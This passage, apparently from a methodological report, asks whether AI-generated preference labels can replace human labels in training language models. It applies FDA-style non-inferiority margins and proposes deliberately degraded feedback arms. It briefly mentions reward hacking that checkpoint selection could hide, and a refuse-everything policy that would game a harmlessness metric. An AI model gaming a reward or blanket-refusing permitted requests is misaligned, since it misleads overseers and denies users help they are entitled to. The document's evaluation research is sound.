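Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries themselves and noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes made things up where the AI-feedback policy did not. In one case, the human-feedback policy gave the writer's age as 20, which was not in the post. The AI-feedback policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended a summary with a question that the writer hadn't asked. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but the sample was too small to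 rule one out.

### How much of the gain was length

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. People often prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would have won if the answers had been equally long. For summaries, this adjustment cut the advantage of human feedback over the baseline from 23 points to 11, so length may explain about half of the apparent benefit of human feedback.

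The corrected figures are rough. In a separate evaluation, of policies trained on a mixture of human and AI labels, the human-feedback policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, close to the 73% in the main one. After correction the two figures were 67% and 61%. That gap of 6 points between evaluations is larger than any difference between human and AI feedback in the table. (The mixture itself brought no improvement over human labels alone.)

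The fall from 50% to 47% in the direct comparison may be an artefact of the method. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then took its prediction at a ratio of 1. But the average ratio exceeds 1 even when two policies write equally long answers overall. If one policy's answer is twice as long as the other's on one prompt and half as long on the next, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. When longer answers tend to win, setting the ratio to 1 therefore lowers the estimated win rate of the policy whose length is the numerator, here the AI-feedback policy, by a few points.

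### Choices that blurred the comparison

AI judgement also influenced the human-feedback arm. Lee and colleagues saved copies of each policy during training and shortlisted four that earned high rewards. An off-the-shelf language model compared each copy's answers with the SFT baseline's, and the researchers read about a dozen examples before making the final choice. They used this procedure in both arms, so the same model influenced the choice of both final policies. The procedure could also have hidden reward hacking that spoiled a policy late in training, because the researchers would have picked an earlier copy. The overall effect was probably modest, since choosing among four copies is a much weaker influence than tens of thousands of labels, but it would tend to make the arms look alike.

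The AI-feedback arm also relied on human labels. Lee and colleagues tried ten or eleven prompts for each task on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs that people had already labelled, and kept the prompt whose labels matched the human ones most often. This raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% on summaries and from 69.4% to 72.1% on harmlessness. A developer with no human labels could not have chosen a prompt this way. The experiment is therefore evidence for AI feedback tuned against a few thousand human labels, which is still far cheaper than labelling everything by hand.

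Lee and colleagues compare the AI labeller's 78.0% agreement rate with earlier estimates that human annotators agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of this dataset. The comparison favours the AI labeller because its agreement was calculated only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, and those pairs are presumably easier.

The arms also differed in the form of their labels. An AI label was a probability, which reflected how close the comparison was, while a human label recorded only the choice. On summaries, Lee and colleagues also started the AI-feedback reward model from the SFT baseline and the human-feedback one from plain PaLM 2 XS, because each choice gave better accuracy on held-out human preferences. The gain was only about a point in either case.

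The design worked against AI feedback by giving both arms the same number of labels, although at the estimated prices a developer could buy about 11 AI labels for the cost of one human label. Using the same pairs in both arms is the right way to compare label quality, but it leaves out AI feedback's price advantage.

The largest difference between the arms was in harmlessness, where AI feedback led by 12 points. But the raters judged only whether each answer was harmful, so a policy that politely refused every request would have scored close to 100%. Lee and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so no policy had to manage both. There is some evidence of a trade-off. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that basic AI feedback made answers more harmless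 but sometimes less correct, so they proposed a hybrid of human and AI feedback. The 12-point difference is good evidence that AI feedback can reduce harmful answers, but not that the resulting assistant was better overall.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Lee and colleagues also tested how often each reward model picked the answer that people had preferred, on pairs held out from training. Those trained on human labels were more accurate on every task: 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness. The policies trained with AI feedback were still about level with the human-feedback policies on two tasks and better on the third, so comparing only the reward models would have made AI feedback look worse than it was.

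The test itself partly explains the gap. The held-out labels came from the same annotators and instructions as the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, including ones that don't improve the quality of an answer. Lee and colleagues make a similar point when they call the gap natural.

The comparison may also depend on the unfamiliar answers that a policy starts to write during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs, while strong language models acting as judges do better. A small reward model trained on a judge's labels would not necessarily generalise as well as the judge, because it sees only the answers in the dataset. A result from Lee and colleagues suggests that some of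 the judge's advantage is lost. They trained one policy on scores from 1 to 10 that PaLM 2 XS gave each answer during training, and another using a reward model that had learned from PaLM 2 XS's labels. People preferred the first policy's summaries 60% of the time.

The more accurate of two AI-labelled reward models led to the worse policy. Labels from a simpler prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy on summaries, compared with 74.2% for the prompt that Lee and colleagues finally used.

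The evaluation may also have been too insensitive to detect a difference in label quality. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a poor labeller, PaLM 2 XS. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the summaries were swapped.

| Source of the labels for summaries | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's win rate against SFT baseline | The same, corrected for length |
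|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by 13 points but the win rate falls by only 5, or by 2 after correcting for length. Perhaps most of what a small model can learn about summarising from feedback is simple, such as including more of the post's details, and it can learn this from almost any labeller. If so, human and AI feedback should tie on this task, and a tie would be little evidence of how they compare on tasks that need finer judgement.

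### Gains that came from something else

Developers who cite successes of AI feedback often mean experiments that had no matching human-feedback arm. The most prominent is Constitutional AI, whose reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human ones (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025). The final policy beat supervised fine-tuning, but that result reflects the whole training process, including the self-revision stage. It can't show how the same policy would have behaved with human harmlessness labels. Lee and colleagues give the lack of a direct comparison as a reason for running their own.

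In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the gains came from AI feedback at all. Developers of open models commonly fine-tuned them on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. The second stage might have helped only because it was the first to use GPT-4.

Researchers trained base models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, on the same prompts in different ways. In the usual recipe, the model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. For most base models, this gave a win rate more than 10 points higher than fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without any preference training, did as well as the usual recipe or better.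 When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results followed the same pattern when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The setup favoured AI feedback, since the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the preferences and judged the final policies. Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation using a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparing pairs of the student's answers shows which is better, but few of them are as good as the teacher's, so copying the teacher works better than choosing among the student's own attempts.

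Sharma and colleagues trained no policy on human labels, so their results don't show that AI feedback is worse than human feedback. They also warn against extending the results to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

A tie between AI and human feedback can depend on the SFT baseline. If the baseline is already close to the labeller's own standard, both kinds of feedback may add almost nothing. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the baseline for summaries left much room for improvement. It had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and the policies trained with feedback beat those summaries about 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries by PaLM 2 L might have produced much of the same improvement without preference labels.

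### A later comparison with a weaker control

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also trains otherwise identical policies on human labels alone and on AI labels alone. It does so to evaluate its main proposal, a method that sends only the hardest pairs to human labellers.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and then trained copies of it with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and the Reddit summaries, both of which Lee and colleagues had used. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results on a test set of 4,000 prompts. They chose a judge from a different company from the labeller's because models tend to favour text from their own family.

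The researchers considered the original human labels too noisy to serve as the standard, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Their main comparison uses the cleaned labels, but they also trained policies on the original ones.

| Labels used for training | Win rate against SFT baseline, dialogue | Win rate against SFT baseline, summaries |
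|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, cleaned by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |

On summaries, AI feedback kept nearly all of the benefit of human feedback, regardless of which human labels served as the control. Sampling error from the test prompts makes each difference between two policies uncertain by roughly 2 points, so a loss of more than about 3 points is unlikely. This agrees with the earlier result from Google, which used a different labeller, policy and training method.

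In the dialogue experiment, the result depended on which labels served as the control. The policy trained on AI feedback did 6.5 points worse than the one trained on the cleaned labels, and no better than the SFT baseline. It did only 1.8 points worse than the policy trained on the original labels, a difference that could be due to chance, but that policy was itself barely distinguishable from the baseline. A developer who tested only against the original labels could therefore have mistaken a useless AI labeller for a non-inferior one.

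The cleaned labels may not count as human feedback, because a model changed a quarter of them and the policy improved as a result. They are a better standard in that they have an effect for AI feedback to preserve, but AI feedback lost to people and a model combined, not to people alone. The last row of the table also favours a combination. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used human labels for only 6% to 7% of the pairs, chosen where GPT-4o was most likely to be wrong, and the resulting policies beat both human-labelled ones. If adding a small number of well-chosen human labels to AI labels works better than using either alone, matching human feedback may be a lower standard than a developer needs to accept.

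The judge is another weakness, because a language model may share some of GPT-4o's biases even if another company built it, and this would favour the AI-labelled policies. That possibility makes their loss on dialogue more convincing and their near-tie on summaries less convincing.

### No match at current scale

No experiment found so far trains matched policies on human and AI labels at the scale of today's leading models. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses part of this design. It retrained one policy on the same pairs of answers with labels from two sources, which isolates the effect of the labels. However, the sources were a rule-based labeller and an AI judge, so the experiment compares two automatic methods. The rule-based labeller also selected the pairs, so no policy was trained on the judge's own selection. The experiments by Xia and colleagues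 don't fill the gap either, because they simulated the human labels, the AI labels or both.

The older results are hard to extrapolate to current models. Today's AI labellers are far more capable than PaLM 2 L or GPT-4o and may notice errors that hurried annotators miss, which would favour AI feedback. But today's policies are also more capable and may be better at finding answers that labellers overrate. Which effect is larger probably varies by task, and a tie between small models on Reddit summaries provides little evidence about which it would be.

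## Choosing the margin from past trials of human feedback

Lee and colleagues set no margin before they compared AI and human feedback. Drug companies have to justify their margins with evidence about the older treatment. Researchers can derive a margin for AI feedback in the same way, from past experiments on human feedback, but its size depends heavily on which experiments they use.

### How the FDA set a margin for reteplase

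Reteplase dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. An older drug, streptokinase, already saved lives by doing this, so researchers tested reteplase against streptokinase instead of a placebo.

To set the margin, the FDA pooled past placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. The drug had lowered mortality by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1. The FDA used 2.1 as M1, the whole effect it was willing to assume. It judged that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so the margin, M2, was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out a 1.05-point increase in mortality with reteplase compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

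Using the lower end of the interval guards against overestimating the older drug's effect. Suppose streptokinase really lowered mortality by only 2.1 points, but the FDA had set M1 at 2.6. A new drug with mortality 2.3 points above streptokinase's would have been worse than a placebo but still within M1.

Choosing to preserve half of the benefit is a separate judgement about how much of it is acceptable for patients to lose. Relias Media's *Trials demonstrate clot-busting superiority*, a trade-press report on the trial, remarked that most people would not consider keeping half of a benefit a great victory.

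### Two intervals or one

Statisticians call this the fixed-margin method. It uses two 95% intervals, one for the older drug's effect in past trials and one for the new drug's loss in the current trial. Let E be the estimated effect of the older drug and L the estimated loss from switching, so that E − L estimates the new drug's effect over no treatment. The new drug passes M1 if

E − L > 1.96 × (SE_past + SE_new)

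where the two SEs are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in E and L.

The synthesis method treats the past and current trials as one body of evidence and calculates a single interval. Independent errors partly cancel, so the condition becomes

E − L > 1.96 × √(SE_past² + SE_new²)

If both standard errors are 1 point, the new drug needs an estimated effect of at least 3.9 points under the fixed-margin method but only 2.8 under synthesis. To test whether the new drug keeps half of the effect, investigators halve E and SE_past in either formula.

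Regulators disagree about when to allow synthesis. The FDA accepts it for M2 but prefers the fixed-margin method for M1, because its extra caution leaves room for the older drug's effect to have weakened somewhat since the past trials. The EMA takes nearly the opposite position in its draft. It might accept synthesis as evidence that a drug works at all, but it wants a fixed margin for claims about relative efficacy. With synthesis, researchers specify only the fraction of the effect to keep, so doctors don't get to judge whether a particular loss, in points, would be acceptable.

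Both methods can show when a claim of "no significant difference" is weak. Ximelagatran was a new drug to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and it was tested against the established drug, warfarin. From six placebo-controlled trials, the FDA calculated that going without warfarin would multiply the risk by at least 1.90, so M1 was 1.90. M2 was half of that effect, which on a ratio scale is the square root, 1.38. In the trial, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not significant because the interval includes 1, but the interval also extends above 1.90, so the trial could not rule out the loss of warfarin's entire effect. The drug also failed under the synthesis method.

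### A margin for the summary experiment

The experiment by Lee and colleagues can illustrate the calculation, with human feedback as the older treatment. They don't report the number of comparisons for each task, so this example uses an assumed 700 independent comparisons for each policy, about a third of their roughly 2,000 rating instances.

The human-feedback policy's summaries beat the SFT baseline's 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split. With 700 comparisons, the margin of error is 3.3 points, so M1 is 19.7 points and M2, half of M1, is 9.9. The AI-feedback policy won 71% of the time, 2 points less than the human-feedback policy. The upper end of the interval for that difference is 6.7 points, about 3 points below M2, so AI feedback passes.

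Correcting the win rates for length changes the result. The advantage of human feedback falls to 11 points, so M1 is 7.4 and M2 is 3.7. The estimated loss is still 2 points, but the upper end of its interval is 7.1, so AI feedback narrowly passes M1 and clearly fails M2. The same calculation for helpfulness gives similar results.

| Task | Effect of human feedback | M1 | M2 | Loss with AI feedback | Upper end of loss | Passes |
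|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 23 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 2 | 6.7 | M1 and M2 |
| Summaries, corrected for length | 11 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2 | 7.1 | M1 only |
| Helpfulness | 14 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 1 | 6.0 | M1 only |
| Helpfulness, corrected for length | 11 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0 | 5.1 | M1 only |

*All figures are in percentage points and assume 700 comparisons for each policy.*

In the last row the two kinds of feedback tie exactly, but AI feedback still fails M2 because the experiment is too small to rule out a loss of 3.7 points. If the corrected win rates for summaries stayed at 61% and 59%, about 2,750 comparisons for each policy would be enough to pass.

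The pass on uncorrected summaries doesn't depend much on the assumed sample size, since about 315 comparisons would have been enough. The narrow pass on corrected summaries does, because with fewer than about 660 comparisons AI feedback would have failed M1 as well. AI feedback would also fail on corrected summaries if M1 were based on the lower end of a 99% interval, which would reduce it to about 6.2 points. The FDA suggests this stricter rule when the older treatment's effect comes from a single trial.

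The calculation probably overstates the uncertainty from sampling, because the policies answered the same prompts and three people rated each set of answers. However, it ignores chance differences between training runs and errors in the length correction, which would add uncertainty. Using the corrected win rate of 67% from the researchers' second evaluation would raise M1 from 7.4 to 13.5.

The illustration also departs from the proper method by taking M1 from the same experiment that it tests, after the results were known.

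Because the experiment included the SFT baseline, it also tests directly whether AI feedback worked. After correction for length, the AI-feedback policy beat the baseline by 9 points, with an interval from about 5.4 to 12.6. That is much stronger evidence of an effect than the narrow pass on M1. The baseline also allows a direct test of whether AI feedback kept half of the human-feedback policy's 11-point gain. Half of that gain is 5.5 points, which the AI-feedback policy exceeded by 3.5. The interval for this difference runs from about −0.6 to 7.6. Because it includes zero, even this more efficient test doesn't quite establish that AI feedback kept half the gain.

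### Whether human feedback still adds as much

A margin taken from past trials relies on the constancy assumption. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) tested this assumption on 2,489 placebo-controlled medical trials from 236 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). Treatment effects tended to shrink over time in 58.5% of the meta-analyses, and placebo patients' outcomes tended to improve over time in about the same share. Duro and colleagues estimate that the effect in the newest trial is typically 12% smaller than the pooled effect in the earlier trials.

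The trend is weak, and part of it may come from publication bias. If journals favour striking early results, later trials will show smaller effects even when the treatment hasn't changed. An inflated early estimate is just as harmful to a non-inferiority trial as a real decline, because both make M1 too large.

A new round of human feedback probably adds less to an SFT baseline today than it did in 2022. A typical baseline then had learned from ordinary text and from answers written by people. Now the web contains a lot of text from preference-trained models, and developers often fine-tune new models on such models' answers, so the baseline has already absorbed some of the effects of earlier human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with AI preferences, which added little or nothing once the baseline had learned from GPT-4's answers.

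The FDA describes a case in cancer treatment where researchers had measured the effect of a standard drug combination against one of its own ingredients instead of a placebo. Because that ingredient probably had some effect, the comparison understated the whole combination's effect. Measuring human feedback against a modern baseline likewise shows only what a further round adds. That effect may be much smaller than the effect in 2022, but it is the right one to use when a developer is deciding how to run the next round.

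There appears to be no estimate of this added effect for today's leading models. The closest recent figures come from a 2025 experiment by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, in which the original human labels added 9.4 points on summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, M1 would be about 7.9 points and M2 about 3.9. AI feedback trailed by 0.2 points, with an upper bound of about 2.4, so it would fall within both margins.

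On dialogue, the interval for the effect of human feedback runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points. Because it extends below zero, there is no M1 on which to base a non-inferiority trial. With human labels cleaned by a reward model, M1 would be about 4.2 points, and AI feedback lost 6.5 points. These effects are much smaller than the 23 and 14 points that Lee and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different training methods and judges, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline over time.

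The FDA had the same problem with aspirin, given to prevent death after a heart attack. In six placebo-controlled trials published between 1974 and 1980, the benefit seemed to shrink over time. In the largest, one of the last two published, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo. The combined estimate was a 14% reduction in the risk of death, but the confidence interval ran from a 31% reduction to an 8% increase. The FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the control in a trial of whether a new drug prevents death. It also refused to exclude the largest trial without a scientific reason, because leaving out trials that found no benefit makes M1 too large.

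Anyone setting a margin for AI feedback may also be tempted to leave out trials in which human feedback failed. Lee and colleagues left out the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, on which neither human nor AI feedback had worked. That may be sensible when choosing a task for an experiment, but estimating M1 from the main results alone would overstate how reliably human feedback works.

Whether the margin is a difference or a ratio also matters. In the streptokinase trials, the death rate among patients on placebo was falling as general care improved. A treatment that prevents a fixed share of deaths saves fewer lives per hundred patients when fewer would have died without it, so 2.1 points would eventually have been too large an M1. The FDA therefore set margins for later clot-dissolving drugs on the ratio of death rates.

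A margin set in percentage points can be too loose when harmful answers are already rare. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, human feedback cut the share of harmful answers from 36% to 24%, a fall of 12 points, or one third. Preserving half of that 12-point effect would give a margin of 6 points. A modern model might give harmful answers only 3% of the time before preference training, and human feedback might again remove a third of them, leaving 2%. An AI-feedback policy that gave harmful answers 7% of the time would then be within the 6-point margin, even though its rate was more than twice that of the model with no preference training. A margin that preserved half of the effect on the ratio scale would allow a rate of only about 2.4%.

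Win rates have a similar problem near 100%. If a policy trained on human feedback beats an old, weak baseline 95% of the time, keeping half of its advantage means a win rate of 72.5% when the advantage is measured in percentage points above 50%, but 81% when it is measured as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The investigators have to choose the scale before they see the results, since the wider margin on the percentage-point scale could let a much worse policy pass.

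Investigators could reduce M1 to allow for these concerns, but the FDA warns against an automatic discount such as "take half" and prefers adjustments based on data about each concern. Model developers can get those data by including a no-feedback arm in the same trial. They can decide in advance what share of human feedback's effect AI feedback must keep, and use the trial to measure that effect on current models.

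### Whether passing M1 should be enough

The FDA's use of M2 was controversial as soon as the agency published its draft guidance in 2010. *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, from the European industry statisticians' federation (EFSPI), argued that a drug tested against a placebo only has to beat the placebo, so a drug tested against an active treatment should only have to show that it would have beaten a placebo, which it does by ruling out M1. By this argument, requiring M2 as well holds some drugs to a higher standard because their trials had a different design.

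EFSPI also called M2 subjective, since companies that consult different experts will choose different values. It asked how a drug could lose half of the older drug's efficacy and still count as "non-inferior", when researchers design superiority trials to detect smaller differences than that. The second objection applies even more strongly to M1, because a drug shown only to meet M1 may have lost nearly all of the older drug's effect.

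In *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials* (2011), Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues defended M2 with the example of bacterial pneumonia. Among patients over 50 without bacteria in their blood, early antibiotics reduced deaths within 21 days from 50% to 16%. A new drug with only a third of that benefit would beat no treatment, but about 39% of patients would still die. Giving it to people who could have had the older drug would harm them. Fleming and colleagues add that sponsors have an interest in wide margins, which allow smaller trials and make success more likely.

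The final guidance of 2016 kept M2. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA did not redefine it, despite industry's complaint that the definition was vague. The FDA is stricter about M1, because a trial that fails to rule out M1 has not shown that the drug works. If M2 was a 50% loss and the trial ruled out only a 52% loss, the FDA may still accept the result.

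Much of this disagreement is about what a trial is for. EFSPI wanted to know whether a drug works, and Fleming and colleagues wanted to know whether it could safely replace one that works better. Both questions apply to AI feedback, but a developer with a no-feedback arm can test directly whether it works. Fleming and colleagues accept that the requirement to preserve an effect may not apply when such an arm is possible, or when the standard treatment doesn't prevent death or irreversible harm. A developer who wants to replace human feedback therefore still needs M2, which isn't necessary for claiming only that AI feedback improves a model.

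Halving M1 doesn't resolve EFSPI's complaint about subjectivity. The FDA describes 50% as usual in trials of heart drugs, partly because a stricter margin would require impractically many patients. Model developers can collect comparisons much more easily than drug trials can recruit patients. If the uncorrected win rates for summaries stayed at 73% and 71%, about 3,000 comparisons for each policy would show that AI feedback kept at least 80% of the effect.

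The EMA objects to justifying a margin only as a fraction of the older treatment's effect, because a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. It wants investigators to explain what the loss would mean for patients. In the summary experiment, a loss of 9.9 points would mean that people preferred the untrained baseline's summary 37% of the time instead of 27%. A developer would have to argue that users could accept this loss, not just that it is half of M1.

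### Whether lower cost justifies a wider margin

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, so a developer might reasonably accept a slightly worse policy in return for the savings. Medical researchers make similar trades. Warfarin can cause bleeding and requires regular blood tests, so Fleming and colleagues would let a safer and more convenient drug preserve a smaller share of warfarin's effect. The FDA also allows a wider M2 for a drug with an important advantage.

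The EMA's draft is stricter and does not let companies widen the margin at the planning stage to account for advantages they assume the new drug will have. Companies should instead show that the drug works, demonstrate the advantage separately, and leave regulators to weigh the two. This separates the estimate of the loss from the decision about whether the loss is worth accepting, so readers who value the saving differently can reach their own conclusions.

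A wider margin is harder to justify for AI feedback than for a safer drug, because the benefit and the loss may fall on different people. A patient who accepts slightly less protection against stroke also gets a lower risk of bleeding. When a developer switches to AI labels, it saves money, while users bear any loss in answer quality. Users share in the saving only if the developer passes it on, for example through lower prices or more safety testing.

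A better way to account for cost is to give both arms the same budget instead of the same number of labels. If the extra AI labels this buys produce a better policy, the measured loss will shrink and AI feedback can meet an ordinary margin. If AI feedback still fails, it is probably making systematic errors that more labels don't correct, and a wider margin would hide them.

Low cost does change the standard where human feedback was never a realistic option, such as when a developer can't pay for human labels in hundreds of languages. Fleming and colleagues make the same exception for patients who can't or won't take warfarin. These patients would otherwise get no treatment, so a new drug only has to beat a placebo. AI feedback in a language without human labellers would only have to beat the SFT baseline, though success there would not justify replacing human labels in English.

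### Why serious harm needs its own margin

If average helpfulness drops slightly, some users get a slightly less useful answer, and they can often ask again. But if a model gives a suicidal person dangerous advice, nobody can undo the harm. The FDA generally wants a stricter M2 when a treatment's failure is irreversible, and the EMA bases safety margins on how much additional risk is acceptable.

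Suppose that on a certain kind of risky request, a baseline model gives a dangerous answer 4 times in 10,000 and human feedback reduces this to 1 in 10,000. A margin of 5 percentage points, which might be sensible for a win rate, would allow 501 dangerous answers in 10,000. A margin that preserves half of the effect in percentage points would still allow 2.5 in 10,000. If users made ten million such requests a day, dangerous answers could rise from 1,000 to 2,500 a day under this second margin, and AI feedback would still count as non-inferior.

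An extra 1,500 such answers might be acceptable if they were merely rude, but hardly if they helped someone make a poison. The developer therefore has to start from the largest increase in a particular harm that it can justify when setting the margin, even though ruling out a small increase in a rare event takes far more test cases than comparing average helpfulness.

The investigators also have to test each serious harm separately from the win rate. A policy that answers ordinary questions a little more clearly could gain several points of win rate, more than enough to offset a few additional dangerous answers in the average. If the trial used a single margin for overall quality, that policy could pass as non-inferior, or even superior, while being more dangerous than the one it replaced.

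## Tests with deliberately bad feedback: whether an evaluation can detect a difference

A non-inferiority margin of 5 points is useful only if the evaluation can detect a loss of 5 points. Alignment researchers can usually check this directly by including policies trained on no labels or on bad ones. Medical researchers can rarely run an equivalent check. Including these policies harms nobody as long as nobody deploys them, and the main drawback is the extra training.

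### What the extra arms show

If the human-feedback policy wins 70% of comparisons against the no-feedback arm (the SFT baseline), human feedback works on these prompts and the evaluation can detect an effect of 20 percentage points above an even split, but it could still miss a loss of 5 points.

A degraded-feedback arm tests whether the evaluation can detect a small loss in quality. Researchers reverse a known share of the human labels and train another policy on the resulting dataset, with everything else unchanged. Suppose this policy's true win rate against the baseline is 65%, compared with 70% for the policy trained on the original labels. The evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a significant difference with about 1,400 comparisons per policy, but only about a 12% chance with 100.

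The researchers can also run the non-inferiority test on a policy trained on deliberately damaged labels. If the damage pushes the true loss beyond the margin and the policy still passes, a pass for AI feedback on the same evaluation is very weak evidence of non-inferiority.

If the degraded policy ties with the human-feedback policy, either the reversed labels did no damage or the evaluation failed to detect it. The researchers know how many labels they reversed, but not how much worse this made the policy, so it helps to train several policies, with perhaps 10%, 25% and 50% of the labels reversed. When 50% are reversed at random, the labels carry no information about what people prefer. If even that policy scores as highly as the human-feedback one, the evaluation detected no benefit from the human labels.

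The coin-toss policy is also closer to a placebo than the SFT baseline, which gets no preference training. It trains on the same answers for the same number of steps as the policies trained on real feedback, so any improvement can't come from the preferences.

### How quickly wrong labels do damage

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how increasing the share of wrong labels affects the trained policy. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful answers. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the correct labels, and they corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. The same reward model then compared each policy's outputs with the SFT baseline's.

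Policies still beat the baseline with 45% of the labels wrong, and lost to it only when the labels were completely random. Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the share was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the share was above 40%.

The small early losses are unlikely to be due to an insensitive judge, because the judge was the same model that had defined the correct labels. Some of the effect may come from the scale, since a policy that already wins nearly every comparison has little room to show an improvement. Policies also seem to tolerate moderate label error. Beating the SFT baseline is a very weak test of feedback, because labels only slightly better than chance can pass it.

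Researchers who build a degraded arm also have to allow for the errors that human labels already contain. Gao and colleagues collected estimates from earlier studies and put the usual share of wrong labels at 20% to 40%. If a share n of the labels is wrong and researchers reverse a share f at random, they also correct some of the wrong ones, so the new share of wrong labels is

n + f(1 − 2n)

If 30% of the labels are already wrong, reversing a quarter of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to only 40%. Raising it to 45% requires reversing 37.5% of them.

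The training method also affects whether bad feedback produces a worse policy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modified DPO loss. In theory, this loss leads to the same optimal policy from randomly corrupted labels as from clean ones, as long as the developer doesn't underestimate the share of errors. With such a loss, the degraded policy might be no worse than the original, so a tie wouldn't show whether the evaluation can detect a difference. Researchers therefore also need a degraded arm whose errors follow a pattern, such as always preferring the answer that agrees with the user, because more data or a better loss can't average out those errors.

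### A tiny labeller that matched people

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M as a labeller, a 2022 model that looks far too weak for the job with only 125 million parameters. They trained it on some of the human labels for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, then had it label the remaining pairs. They then trained policies of up to 13 billion parameters on those remaining pairs, using either OPT-125M's labels or the original human ones.

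A reward model scored policies trained on OPT-125M's labels about as highly as those trained on human labels. Over five repetitions with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the average scores were 4.81 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances Tao and Li report imply that single runs typically differed from these averages by about 0.35, so the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 also compared answers from five pairs of policies and rated each pair about equal, but with 100 prompts per comparison, each result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Larger labellers made little difference, and the policy trained on GPT-4's labels was no better than the one trained on OPT-125M's.

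If an evaluation can't distinguish GPT-4's labels from those of a model as small as OPT-125M, it may not be able to detect label quality at all. Another of Tao and Li's experiments gives some support for this. They split OPT-125M's labels by whether they matched the human annotator's choice and trained a policy on each group.

| Labels used for training | Match with human labels | Policy's score | Gain over the untuned model |
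|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.63 | 2.41 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| OPT-125M, only where it matched people | 100% | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| OPT-125M, only where it contradicted people | 0% | 4.01 | 1.79 |

Labels that contradicted people every time still produced 69% of the full gain, but these gains are measured from a model with no fine-tuning. Each policy first learned to imitate the answers its labeller had chosen, then trained on preferences. Among the contradictory pairs, the chosen answers averaged 5.17 on the same scale and the rejected ones 5.53, while the untuned model's answers averaged about 2.2. Imitating either set would probably have raised the score a great deal. Comparing each policy with a copy trained only by imitation would show what the preferences added.

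The tie may also be genuine. OPT-125M had learned the task from human labels, and a model that learns from many inconsistent labels can average out individual annotators' mistakes. Its 60.6% match with people sounds poor, but suppose that the model and the annotators were each wrong on 27% of pairs, independently of each other. They would then disagree on

2 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 39%

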